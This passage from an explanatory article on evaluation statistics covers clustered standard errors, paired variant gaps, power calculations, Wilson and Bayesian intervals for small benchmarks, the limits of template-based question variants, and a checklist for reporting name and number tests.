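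In practice, testers don't know the two variances and have to estimate the error from the scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error. It starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of answers from the same template:

clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1/N²) × sum of (first score − average) × (second score − average)

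Here N is the total number of answers, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The product is positive when both answers are right or both are wrong. In the example, the 100 × 50 × 49 = 245,000 ordered pairs have an average product of 0.06. They add 0.000588 to the ordinary 0.000018, which gives the same 0.000606 as before. In real data from MGSM, where each problem appears in ten languages, Miller found a clustered error of 1.62 points, compared with an ordinary error of 0.86.

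The correct standard error also depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For a claim about these 100 templates only, differences between templates are not a source of error, and the standard error is √(0.03/5,000), or 0.24 points. The figure of 0.4 is therefore wrong both for these templates and for the wider population.

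Tests with the same average score can differ in how much of the variation in scores comes from variants of the same question and how much comes from differences between questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that publication, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. Word problems about tables had more consistent results on the same question than logic questions did, but larger differences between questions. A test like the table problems would gain less from extra variants and more from extra templates.

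### Pairing and the smallest detectable gap

To estimate a variant gap, the tester should subtract each template's average score on the variants from its score on the original. This removes most of the differences in difficulty between templates. If the original behaves like one more variant, a single answer to it has a variance of 0.03, and the average of 50 variants has a variance of 0.03/50 = 0.0006. Over 100 templates:

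standard error of the gap = √((0.03 + 0.0006)/100) = 0.0175, or 1.75 points

Comparing the two averages without pairing would give an error of 3.9 points. The mixed model that Długosz and colleagues used gains precision in a way similar to pairing.

With pairing, an observed gap has to reach 1.96 × 1.75 = 3.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. Adding variants barely lowers this threshold, because nearly all the remaining error comes from having only one answer to each original. Even with unlimited variants, the standard error would be 1.73 points and the threshold would still be 3.4.

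A true gap of exactly 3.4 points would still go undetected about half the time, because chance would push the observed gap below the threshold as often as above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, called 80% power, the true gap must be about (1.96 + 0.84) × 1.75 = 4.9 points. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed, which here becomes:

number of templates = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0306 / gap²

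Detecting a gap of 3 points requires about 267 templates, and detecting a gap of 2 points requires about 600. These figures assume that the gap is similar for every template. If memorisation affects only a few templates, the gap will vary more and the test will need more templates.

Asking each original several times can also help, but only by reducing the effect of random variation in the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If half of the 0.03 is prediction noise, ten answers to each original would reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points and the threshold to 2.6. The other half would remain, because an original's particular numbers may happen to be easy for the model.

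Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always choose its most likely next token, unless people will use the model that way. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions.

Adding more questions to an evaluation doesn't reduce some errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about the choice of prompt, temperature and judge. If a gap exists only with one prompt, a test that uses only that prompt will give a precise but misleading estimate. Running the whole comparison with several prompts is a way to check for this.

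Testing many models or conditions also produces some false positives. *evalci* (2026) describes software that corrects for this when comparing all pairs of models. The software can also calculate clustered standard errors and the number of questions a test needs.

### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

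The problem is easiest to see when accuracy is near 100%. If a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, which includes impossible values. If it answers all 100 correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the model's accuracy were certain.

The researchers recommend the Wilson interval, where p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96:

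[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

On a test of 100 questions, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 93.0% to 99.4% for 98 correct answers and from 96.3% to 100% for 100. The other recommended method is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely and updates this with the results. For 100 correct answers, it runs from 96.4% to just under 100%.

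The Wilson interval assumes independent questions, so it suits a set of original questions that a model answers once each, but not 50 variants of each template. Bowyer and colleagues found in small simulations that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. They recommend a similar model for small paired comparisons and provide code for both models.

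### What templates cannot test

Templates work best for problems with a definite structure and an answer that a program can compute. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes template-based variants as effective but expensive to run and limited in domain. A program can easily recalculate the number of toys in a box, but an expert may have to decide, case by case, how a patient's treatment should change when one reading changes.

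Variants can also be unrealistic. Choosing each value separately may produce a grandmother younger than her daughter or apples at $64 a kilogram. If a model challenges the question or treats a value as a misprint, its answer counts as wrong, even though a sensible person might do the same. Rules can prevent the worst combinations, and people can rate a sample of variants for plausibility. But very strict rules leave variants so similar to the original that they test little.

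Invented names prevent a model from answering from memory, but few real documents contain only invented names. A company that wants to know how a model will perform on its own customer records should test it with names that have the same mix of origins, lengths and rarity as those records.

Even a well-built test goes out of date if developers train on its public templates. This has probably happened if scores on the old templates keep rising while scores on new private ones do not.

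### Reporting checklist

A report on a name or number test should include:

- the source and publication date of the originals, how the testers chose them, and which ones they left out
- the templates and rules, or examples and a hash if the templates are private
- the sizes of the numbers in the originals and variants, including intermediate results and answers
- the lists of names, with their origin, rarity and length in tokens
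- how many variants people read, how many faults they found, and how well people did on both versions
- the exact model version, prompts, temperature, reasoning setting, answer length limit and tools
- the error rate of the answer parser on originals and variants, and the number of truncated answers
- accuracy in each condition separately, with and without a calculator
- the number of templates and of variants per template, with clustered or Bayesian intervals
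- the paired variant gap, its interval, and the smallest gap the test had an 80% chance of detecting
- the share of answers that changed from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and to the original question's old answer
- all-variants accuracy, alongside the figure that independent errors would give
- the number of models and comparisons tested, including those with no significant effect
- the individual answers, so that others can repeat the analysis
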